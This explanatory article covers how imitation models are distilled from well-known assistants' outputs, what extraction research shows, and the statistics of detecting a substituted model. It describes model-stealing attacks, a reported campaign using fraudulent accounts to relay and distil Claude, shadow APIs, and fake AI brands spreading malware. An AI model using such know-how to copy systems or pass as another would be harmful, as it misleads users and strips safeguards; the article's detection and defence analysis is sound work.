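# Impersonating a trusted AI assistant by training a copy on its outputs

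## What it means for one AI assistant to pass as another

One AI system impersonates another when a person, a test or a computer program mistakes it for the other system. This can happen when a developer collects the answers of a well-known assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and trains a second model on them until its answers resemble the originals. The second model is called an imitation model, and the assistant it resembles is the target assistant. Developers often have ordinary reasons for doing this and may not intend the resemblance, but whoever receives the answers can still mistake their source.

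A company might buy access to a well-known assistant through a reseller. When an employee asks about a contract, a courteous, well-organised reply appears under the assistant's name. The company also runs a purchasing agent, an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser and a payment account to pursue a goal with little supervision. The agent orders summaries of suppliers' offers from the same reseller, and each summary arrives with the assistant's name in a separate field that the reseller filled in. Neither the employee nor the agent has any contact with the computers that produced the text.

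A professional auditor may be no better placed to tell which model wrote a reply. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped models, considers a reseller that advertises one model, bills every request as a call to that model, and returns only text. An outsider can't see which model runs on the reseller's machines, so they have to infer it from the text or get other evidence.

### How a model comes to answer like an assistant

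A language model produces text one piece at a time. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the example "Mary had a little". The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one of the likelier ones, here almost certainly "lamb", adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same model can word its answers to the same question differently. Anyone who wants to recognise a model by its text has to allow for this variation.

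The probabilities come from training. During pre-training, the model processes enormous amounts of text from websites, books and forums, predicting the next word at each step. Training software compares each prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct word more probable.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. When CSET gave an OpenAI model the sentence "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", the model continued with working code. A base model would probably fail if the same task came as a polite request, because it would treat the request as more text to continue. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico compares two versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, on a message from someone overwhelmed with work who wanted advice. The base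 version continued the message, while the version with further training replied as an assistant would.

That further training, known as post-training, gives an assistant most of its recognisable manner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says the company uses such methods to train Claude to converse naturally and respond warmly. Makers also use this stage to teach a model which requests to refuse and what to call itself. The name is less fixed than the rest, since the operator of a service can also supply one in hidden instructions placed before the conversation.

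An AI product contains more than its model. For example, the safety report distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Some systems also include filters that block harmful requests or answers. A developer who trains on an assistant's answers can reproduce some of the model's behaviour but does not obtain the original company's filters.

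### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). It works like pre-training, except that the student learns to predict text the teacher generated.

Suppose a user asks whether bleach and vinegar together will clear a blocked drain, and the target assistant replies: "Please don't mix them. Together they release chlorine gas, which can injure your lungs. Try baking soda and hot water first. Shall I list the steps?" The developer adds the question and the reply to the student's training material. Before training, the student might give the opening word "Yes" a probability of 40 per cent and "Please" 1 per cent. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the word the target used, which here is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters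 to reduce the loss. If the probability of "Please" rises to 30 per cent, the loss on that word falls to about 1.2. The same calculation applies to every later word in the reply and to thousands of other replies.

Training on this one exchange makes the student slightly more likely to state a correct fact about chlorine, warn before it explains, suggest a safer alternative and close with an offer of help. The student learns nothing about the target's name, which the reply does not contain.

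Training on such pairs can also change answers to questions that were never in the collection. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on a question and an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training included no demonstrations of German replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah say they are unsure how complete the account is. If it is broadly right, a student could pick up a general manner from a limited set of answers, and a model trained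 on many descriptions of a famous assistant might reproduce some of that assistant's traits when given its name.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. The fine-tuned models had already been pre-trained, so the examples redirected abilities that were largely in place. The report adds that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs an existing teacher model, but that it can quickly spread advanced capabilities, even from models whose parameters are private.

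Training one model on another's outputs is often routine. AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges while accusing three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. That dispute concerns consent and terms of service. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) defines an imitation attack as an attempt to reconstruct a model without authorisation or knowledge of its internals. It gives the main motives as avoiding the owner's charges and offering a competing service, and does not include deceiving users about which model is answering. Model extraction is a broader term for recovering a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it from outside.

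### Four things a copy may share with its target

A claim that one model "copies" another can refer to the other model's style, name, abilities or safety behaviour, and evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the rest.

Style includes tone, length, layout, favourite phrases and habits such as the closing offer in the drain example. It is present in nearly every answer, so nearly every training example teaches it. Self-identification is the name or maker a model gives when asked who it is. Most answers contain no name, but a few that do, or one line of operator instructions, may be enough to set it. A model can also give another assistant's name without resembling that assistant much in other ways. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own under questioning, but this doesn't show how closely those models resembled the companies' products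 in other respects.

Abilities are harder to judge from a few exchanges. An imitation model may copy the confident style of a good tax answer and still get the tax wrong. It shares the target's ability only if it can correctly solve problems it has not seen before, and a polished answer to an easy question is weak evidence that it can.

Safety behaviour covers what a model refuses, what it warns about and how it handles a person in distress. It appears mainly in response to risky requests, so a developer who collects answers about programming will get few examples of it. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion and its announcement reports no measurement of it. The account by Marks and colleagues gives some reason to expect partial transfer, because careful answers on harmless subjects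 may still suggest a careful character. Both positions could be right if general caution carries over and specific refusals do not, but only experiments can show how much of either survives.

### Who is judging

Whether a copy passes depends on the observer, meaning whoever judges which system is answering, and on the information that observer holds.

To recognize an assistant, a person usually has one conversation, the name on the screen, and a memory of how the assistant tends to write. That memory is mostly of style, which an imitation model learns easily. A careful user could ask the real assistant the same question in another window, but someone with no reason for suspicion is unlikely to.

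An automated test can send hundreds of prompts and compare the answers statistically. It may look for a behavioural fingerprint, a set of patterns in a model's answers that a single reader would never notice. The test needs answers from the genuine model for comparison. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of services that pass requests to many models, assumes that the auditor has a trusted source of the genuine model and can sample from it at will. Even with such a source, an honest company may run the genuine model with settings that differ from the auditor's, and *API-TAIL* warns that a test with a single reference installation mistakes these legitimate differences for substitution. Every test therefore has a false positive rate, the share of genuine cases it wrongly flags as substitutes.

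An AI agent can converse and follow up on odd replies as a person does, and it may itself be an instance of the model being imitated. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) tests this case. One model, the distinguisher, questions another and decides whether it is the same model type or an imitator. Beforehand, the imitator can talk without limit to a fresh copy of the distinguisher's model to study its style and reasoning. The imitator relies on instructions and what it picks up in conversation, with no retraining, so the results bear only indirectly on distilled models. The distinguisher is also instructed to be suspicious, which is unusual. An agent sent to buy summaries sees the model name it is given and has no reason to look further unless somebody told it to check.

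### Copied behaviour, copied brand and relayed answers

Several different practices can mislead people about which assistant they are using, and distillation accounts for only one of them.

Criminals commonly copy only an assistant's brand, putting its logo, product name or a similar web address on a page that may contain no AI model at all. Markovic (2026), in *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware*, describes attackers who pose as Perplexity, Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to distribute programs that steal information. Sultan (2026), in *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms*, reports that the security company ANY.RUN examined 1,258 suspicious files and links involving fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and set-up guides. The attackers aimed to steal company passwords and browser sessions, which did not require imitating an assistant's answers.

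A chatbot can mislead users even when its underlying model is genuine, as a case from October 2026 shows. Researchers at the security firm Huntress found that attackers had used ChatGPT's feature for building custom bots to create one named "Plus 5.6". The bot sent users to a false security check that tricked them into running a harmful Windows command (Keverenge, *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, 2026). Its page was on the real ChatGPT site, and some victims could reach it through a sponsored search link (The News International, *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware*, 2026). Custom bots run on ChatGPT itself, so even a perfect test of the underlying model would have found it genuine.

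A third practice is relaying, in which a service secretly passes its customers' requests to another company's model and returns the answers as its own. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, alleges a case of this kind. According to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Anthropic says the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days to send Claude nearly 300,000 requests from customers of its assistant Kimi, mostly to the Opus model, and showed the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told the customers. The allegation comes from a competitor, and Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg.

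In that case the famous assistant wrote the answers and they appeared under another product's name, which is impersonation in reverse. Answers alone can therefore mislead an observer about a model's origins. Text in Claude's style on another company's service could come from a model distilled from Claude or from Claude itself. The difference matters because a distilled model keeps its resemblance after the target's maker closes the accounts, while a relay stops working. A service can do both, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did when it kept some of the exchanges for training. Unofficial resellers, or shadow APIs, create similar uncertainty, since some pass requests to the model they advertise and others may answer with a cheaper one.

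### What is at stake

People trust a known assistant because of published tests, reviews and their own months of use, but none of that evidence is about the copy. The missing evidence may do no harm over a hundred routine letters but matter a great deal when someone asks about a drug dose. Trust also affects what people share. In one example from Anthropic's allegation, 林 writes, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code from several firms along with working access credentials, and all of it went on to Claude, although the engineer had chosen to share it only with Kimi.

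A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. A school might choose an assistant because its maker has trained it to respond carefully to children and runs filters around it. A copy under the same name could be missing the filters and some of that training, and staff who tested it on homework questions would have no reason to notice.

Substitution also costs customers money. *KBF* (2026), a study of ways to identify models, lists 16 commercial models whose prices in March 2026 ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one). A reseller that charged for the most expensive model and supplied the cheapest would keep $4.95 of every $5.00. If the reseller replaced only one request in ten, it would still gain about 50 cents per million tokens. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls this partial replacement dilution, to distinguish it from full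 substitution. *API-TAIL* treats low rates of replacement as the hardest to detect and the most important economically.

Blame can also fall on the wrong company. If an imitation model gives dangerous advice under a famous assistant's name, the company that makes the real assistant will be the first to face complaints, news stories and perhaps a lawsuit. It can search its records and find no such conversation, but that is unlikely to persuade someone who has a screenshot, because the company controls the records.

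## What theory says about copying a model from its outputs

Computer scientists were studying copied models before chat assistants existed, mostly as a form of theft. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines three different aims that someone copying a model might have.

Task accuracy is the easiest goal. The copy has to answer correctly about as often as the target, but it need not make the same mistakes. Fidelity is the probability that copy(x) = target(x) for an input x drawn from a specified range, so it counts agreement on the target's mistakes as well as on its correct answers. Functional equivalence requires copy(x) = target(x) for every possible input.

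Suppose a tax assistant answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. A copy that gets 95 right has higher task accuracy, but its answers must differ from the assistant's on at least five questions. A copy with perfect fidelity on the test gives the same answers as the assistant, including the ten wrong ones. A functionally equivalent copy would also match the assistant on questions outside the test, including misspelt or meaningless ones.

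None of the three aims requires the copy to have the target's parameters. In a common type of network, doubling the parameters that feed into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the outputs unchanged, so no one can tell from outputs alone which version the target uses. To pass as the target, a copy needs only fidelity on the questions the observer asks.

### From small classifiers to one layer of a production model

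Models on early commercial services were easy to copy almost perfectly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested Amazon and BigML, which let customers train prediction models and query them online. The researchers trained models in their own accounts, then used the models' answers to build copies. Each copy took between 650 and 4,013 queries and matched the original on every input they tried. The cheapest, a copy of an Amazon digit classifier, took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

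These models had few parameters, and the services returned a precise confidence score with each answer. Without the scores, the researchers could still match several types of model on more than 99 per cent of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. They reported their results to the affected services in February 2016.

Neural networks proved harder to match. Even when Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small image classifier using its own training images and answers, the copies agreed with it on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test images and about 60 per cent of images made of random noise. Training involves chance, such as in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Coming close to the target's accuracy was easier. In another experiment, a copy trained with 4,000 answers from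 the target and a stock of unlabelled images scored 97.07 per cent on a standard test, compared with the target's 97.36 per cent.

Making a functionally equivalent copy, one that matches the original on every input, can take too many queries to be feasible. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks only 3k units wide, where each input takes one of p values, need on the order of p^k queries to copy this way. These networks return zero almost everywhere, so a copier has to find the tiny region where they don't. For a network 30 units wide that reads image pixels with 256 possible values, that is 256^10, or about 10^24 queries. The theorem covers the worst case, and the same researchers recovered ordinary two-layer networks whose outputs they could read to high precision.

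Production language models also have features that make them harder to copy, though nobody designed them for that purpose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out that these models accept words instead of finely adjustable numbers, contain components that earlier methods could not handle, and are far larger than any network previously extracted. They still recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, up to a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. This layer converts the model's internal state into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The attack also revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, which OpenAI had not published. OpenAI gave permission for the work and confirmed the sizes. The researchers estimated that recovering the same layer of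 two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond a single layer, and the last layer alone can't produce answers.

Later research has recovered more of a model's internals, but from much smaller models and with more access to them. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (3 December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a working equivalent of one complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. The largest block had about 1.05 million parameters, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent even when the original ran at low numerical precision. The researchers made the block for the experiment,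 knew its design, fed it arbitrary lists of numbers and read its full numerical output. Chat services allow none of this, and the largest language models have more than a trillion parameters. Training an imitation is therefore the realistic way to copy a leading assistant, and the most it can aim for is to match the assistant's answers to ordinary questions.

That route is also harder for providers to block, because each request may look like normal use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats the problem as one of monitoring traffic, since a single query may reveal little but weak signals add up over a series of requests. Customers who want to know which model is answering them also learn little from one reply, and probability theory gives the number of replies they need.

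### How much one reply reveals

A model can answer the same question in many ways, each with its own probability. Let P(x) be the probability that the original gives reply x, and Q(x) the probability that the copy does. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

summed over all possible replies. It is 0 when the two models give every reply equally often and 1 when they have no reply in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of replies, as Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, note. Any yes-or-no test sorts replies into two sets, so no test of a single reply can exploit a bigger difference than TV.

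Now suppose a fair coin decides which model replies, and an observer who knows both distributions sees one reply. The best strategy is to name whichever model was more likely to produce it. That guess is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). Since max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|) and each set of probabilities adds up to 1, the sum comes to

½ + TV/2.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same limit for telling human from machine writing and stresses that it comes from the evidence rather than the detector. A better detector can approach the limit but can't pass it, because some replies could have come from either source.

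Suppose a user asks for an imaginary coin toss, and the original answers "heads" 70 per cent of the time and the copy 60 per cent. TV is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. The best guess is "original" after heads and "copy" after tails, which is right 70 per cent of the time when the original is answering and 40 per cent when the copy is. The average is 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing blind.

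### How many replies a test needs

An auditor can ask the question again and count the heads. Assume the auditor accepts a 5 per cent false positive rate and wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of catching a copy that is really there. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of replies as

n = ((1.645 √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.10)² ≈ 136.

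The two constants come from the chosen error rates, and 0.10 is the gap between 70 and 60 per cent. The original gives about 95 heads on average in 136 replies, and the copy about 82. If the auditor flags any service that gives 86 heads or fewer, it will wrongly flag about one genuine service in twenty and catch about four copies in five.

If the copy answers heads 69 per cent of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the same formula gives about 13,000 replies. The gap is ten times smaller, but the number of replies is roughly a hundred times larger, because the expected difference in heads grows in proportion to n while the random scatter grows only with the square root of n.

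| Original's rate for one answer | Copy's rate | TV | Best guess from one reply | Replies for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 55% | about 136 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.05 | 52.5% | about 530 |
| 70% | 69% | 0.01 | 50.5% | about 13,000 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 50.5% | about 160 |

The last row of the table shows that the type of difference matters as well as its size. If the original never gives a certain reply and the copy gives it once in a hundred times, a single appearance identifies the copy, and 160 replies give an 80 per cent chance of seeing one. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018), a paper in probability theory, shows that an observer trying to detect a gap of δ needs on the order of 1/δ² samples when both sources behave like nearly fair coins, but only 1/δ when one source never produces the outcome. An auditor can therefore save many samples by finding a question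 to which one model sometimes gives an answer that the other never gives.

These figures assume one fixed question, independent replies and an auditor who already knows the original's rate exactly. An auditor who has to estimate that rate by sampling the genuine model needs more replies. Independence fails if the service stores its first answer and repeats it, since a thousand identical replies then amount to one observation. When replies are independent, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance between batches of replies approaches 1 exponentially as the batches grow. An observer who asks the same question enough times can therefore detect any lasting difference in how the models answer it, however small.

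### Why a smaller copy falls short, and why few people would notice

An imitation model is often much smaller than its target, so it has less room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) draws on earlier estimates that language models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a hundredth of the target's parameters can store about a hundredth as much. The year an obscure society was founded can't be worked out from other knowledge, so a model has to store it. Even if the model can narrow the year to the last 500 or so, storing the exact one takes about nine bits.

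Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better on such facts than older ones of the same size. However, better training keeps making skills such as reasoning and following instructions possible in smaller models. A small copy can therefore explain a well-known theorem almost as well as its target and still fail to answer questions about the career of a little-known botanist.

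This argument applies only to a target that has filled its capacity, since a smaller model might match one that is larger than it needs to be. A copy with a search tool could also look up facts it had not stored.

An observer will notice a difference between a copy and the original only by asking a question that reveals it. A theorem that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009 makes this precise. For any fixed family of tests and any function, however complex, there is a simple function that none of those tests can tell from the original by more than a small margin. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) restates the theorem, in which "simple" means simple relative to the tests. *Supersimulators* (2025) strengthens it by showing that there are imitations that pass tests much more powerful than the imitations themselves. In its main example, the original function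 can be arbitrarily complex but returns only a yes or a no, whereas a chatbot returns whole replies. The theorems also prove only that an imitation exists, not that training on a target's answers would find it. They do show that a copy of a very complex original need not be very complex itself to pass a limited set of tests.

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, defines a student model as indistinguishable from its teacher if an observer can tell them apart no better than chance plus a margin ε. The definition applies only to a stated ε, type of observer, range of questions, number of queries and amount of computing. Hasan then trained small Qwen and Llama models on 4,000 replies from larger ones and tested them on 1,000 new questions. For the Qwen pair, another language model acted as judge and saw one reply from each model. It picked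 out the teacher's reply 65.8 per cent of the time before training and 58.1 per cent after, counting only cases where swapping the order of the replies did not change its verdict. The remaining differences showed most in formatting, technical subjects and questions with typos or noisy wording.

For the Llama pair, one classifier that Hasan trained to separate teacher from student scored 49.9 per cent, which is chance level, while another scored 54.5 per cent. An auditor using only the first would have concluded that the student was a perfect copy. Any one test gives only a minimum for the true difference between two models, and a better test or a different question may reveal more. Hasan's models were small and the questions came from templates, so the percentages may not apply to leading assistants.

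### Real observers, changing models and long conversations

The observer in these calculations knows exactly how often each model gives each reply. A person relying on memory knows far less, so ½ + TV/2 is an upper limit on their accuracy and doesn't measure how far below that limit they fall.

An observer also needs to know roughly how common copies are. Schnell shows this for detectors of AI writing, and the same arithmetic applies to the coin test above. If 1 per cent of 10,000 services are copies, the test catches 80 of the 100 copies but also flags about 495 of the 9,900 genuine services, so only about 14 per cent of the flagged services are copies. If half the services are copies, the figure rises to 94 per cent with the same error rates.

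The original may also change during the audit. Its maker may update it, and Price and colleagues note that two programs running identical parameters can produce meaningfully different distributions of answers. The 13,000 replies needed to detect a copy with a rate of 69 per cent would just as readily flag the genuine model if new software had lowered its rate to 69 per cent. With that many replies, the auditor can detect a difference this small but can't tell what caused it.

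Long conversations break the assumption that replies are independent, because each reply depends on everything before it. They also let the observer choose each question based on the last answer, which a reader of a finished text can't do. Schnell points out that extra text never hurts an ideal observer, but it isn't guaranteed to help much. Price and colleagues propose a method for measuring the full distance between two models when a service returns only sampled text, and the number of requests it needs grows with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 100 tokens, 20 possible choices at each step and an error of 0.1, their formula gives about 20 million requests, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. An auditor who only needs to know whether two models differ can use far fewer requests, given a question that brings out the difference.

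## Experiments that train a model on another assistant's answers

The earliest experiments on copying modern language models targeted systems that each did one task. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, started from BERT, a general-purpose language model that Google had released publicly. They trained versions of it for four tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative and finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. Then they treated those versions as if they belonged to someone else, sent them queries, and trained fresh copies of BERT on the replies.

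The queries did not have to make sense. On the sentiment task, the target was right 93.1 per cent of the time, and a copy trained only on its answers to strings of random words was right 90.1 per cent of the time. Question answering was harder to copy. The target scored 90.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, while a copy trained on random words scored 79.1 and one trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with scrambled questions scored 86.1. Krishna and colleagues estimated that their most expensive copy cost about $500.

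The copies did less well on fidelity, their rate of agreement with the target. The Wikipedia copy's answers matched the target's with a score of 86.6 on ordinary test questions but 59.2 on scrambled ones. Copying explains only part of the drop, because even models trained in the same way can disagree more on scrambled questions. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models that differed only by chance, and these scored 90.4 against one another on ordinary test questions and 53.0 on scrambled ones.

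The original assistant and its copy in this experiment were built on the same public model, so the copy started with most of the knowledge it needed. People copying ChatGPT lacked this advantage because OpenAI kept its underlying model private and that model was stronger than any open one.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

By 2023 several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90 per cent of ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) checked such claims by building their own imitation models and testing them in several ways.

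The researchers started from three base models: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. Their main collection of ChatGPT answers, taken from the public web, held about 50,000 conversations that users posted on a sharing site, about 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether more imitation data made a better copy.

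About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts. Each worker saw two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and chose the better one or called a tie. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4, used as an automatic judge, showed the same trends but preferred ChatGPT somewhat more strongly. The workers judged only quality, so the figure does not measure how often people would mistake an imitation model's answers for ChatGPT's. The researchers had also removed programming prompts, which crowd workers could not judge reliably but which might have revealed a model's weaknesses.

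Tests with known right answers gave a much worse result. The team used MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On all four, models trained on the broad collection did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data did not help. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 per cent before imitation training and 15 per cent after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Larger base models did steadily better on these tests, which suggested that most of the gap with ChatGPT came from pre-training.

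Imitation worked far better when it was limited to one task. When the researchers trained the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27 per cent, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages also improved the model's summaries of news articles. Its score on a measure of word overlap rose from 27.3 to 33.6, compared with 39.9 for ChatGPT. A copy for one purpose, such as answering billing questions, is therefore easier to make than a copy of the whole assistant.

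Measuring style and content separately explains the crowd workers' high ratings. Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with one ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. They also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, because no copy could be expected to match ChatGPT better than ChatGPT matched itself.

| Comparison with a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before training | Imitation model, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
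|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words used | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

On these measures, the copy's answers resembled ChatGPT's almost as closely as ChatGPT's answers resembled one another. The paper illustrates the danger with a technical question about two machine-learning methods. Both systems replied with an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right. The imitation model's answer was wrong throughout but sounded just as confident.

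Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of the pre-training text, so it could add little new knowledge. They also warned that training a weak model on a strong one's answers may teach it to guess, because it learns to answer confidently on subjects outside its knowledge.

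The researchers cautioned that ChatGPT might have seen some test questions during its own training, which would exaggerate the gap. They had used only simple ways of collecting answers and only direct training on them. They also expected a different outcome where two developers have equally capable base models, since one could then easily copy the other's manner and behaviour. The result therefore described a wide gap between particular models in 2023, and did not show what would happen with a smaller gap or richer training material.

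### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models gave students richer material to train on, because they write out long working before they answer and so show the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that smaller models could learn R1's strong reasoning. R1 is built on a model with 671 billion parameters, while the smallest student that DeepSeek released has 1.5 billion. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students based on Alibaba's Qwen models trained on about 800,000 samples, and DeepSeek reported that they outperformed small models that it had trained to reason directly by reinforcement learning.

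A higher score could still come from ability that the small model already had and rarely used. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of this using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If training only made a model's existing good answers more frequent, its base model should catch up when given enough attempts. Base models did catch up with the versions trained by reinforcement learning, and on one mathematics competition they could solve nearly every problem that the trained models solved.

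A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's written reasoning solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. It had learned to solve problems that the base model did not solve in repeated tries, which Gudibande and colleagues' account of fine-tuning does not predict. The comparison covers one distilled model and one kind of skill, so it does not overturn their 2023 finding about factual knowledge.

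Small models can also learn from commercial assistants, although the benefit depends on how hard the problems are. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, the model scored 0.76 per cent untrained, 3.43 per cent after training on bare questions and answers, and between 51.75 and 54.78 per cent after training on the assistants' solutions. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 11.25 per cent after training on bare questions and answers, and between 12.09 and 16.33 per cent after training on the assistants' solutions. The untrained model's score of below 1 per cent on GSM8K suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer, so part of the large gain there may come from learning how to approach a problem.

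Other evidence supports the idea that a student mainly learns a way of working. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), researchers sorted a teacher's written solutions by whether the final answer was right, and trained students on one kind or the other. Students trained on solutions with wrong answers did about as well as those trained on correct ones, including on a 2026 mathematics competition. The two groups' internal representations also suggested that they had learned a shared reasoning pattern. If the students had mainly learned correct facts from the data, the wrong solutions should have done much more harm.

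*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) concludes that the learning is shallower. It compared how much reasoning models did on each problem with how long people took. Base models tended to reason more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.534, and distilled models matched people significantly less well than their own base models did. The distilled models also showed little structural similarity to their teacher, R1. The two papers measure different things, so a student may learn a teacher's general way of setting out a solution without learning when to think hard. The amount of working on easy and hard problems may therefore distinguish a copy from the original better than the answers do.

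Students can also pick up a teacher's particular weaknesses, which would make a copy more likely to pass a test that looks for them. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes training a Qwen model on explanations from a science model of a different family. When the teacher had over-specialised, its student improved most on the specialist task and lost most on other tasks, as the teacher had.

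Other results show skill carrying over to tasks outside the training material. In *ActionOPD* (2026), researchers trained small models on a stronger model's decisions as an agent. On four benchmarks left out of training, the students' average scores rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a student that eventually beat its teacher on long mathematics problems, though the gains carried over unevenly to other subjects. That method also relies on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which someone who can see only an assistant's text does not have.

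The laboratory results are much more certain than any estimate of how much ability companies have gained by distilling rivals' assistants. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis of Anthropic's accusations in the AI newsletter Interconnects, lists over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude for Moonshot AI and over 13 million for MiniMax. It concludes that DeepSeek's much smaller use of Claude would make a negligible difference to the company's next model. Writers at the law and policy site Just Security point out that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one distillation campaign.

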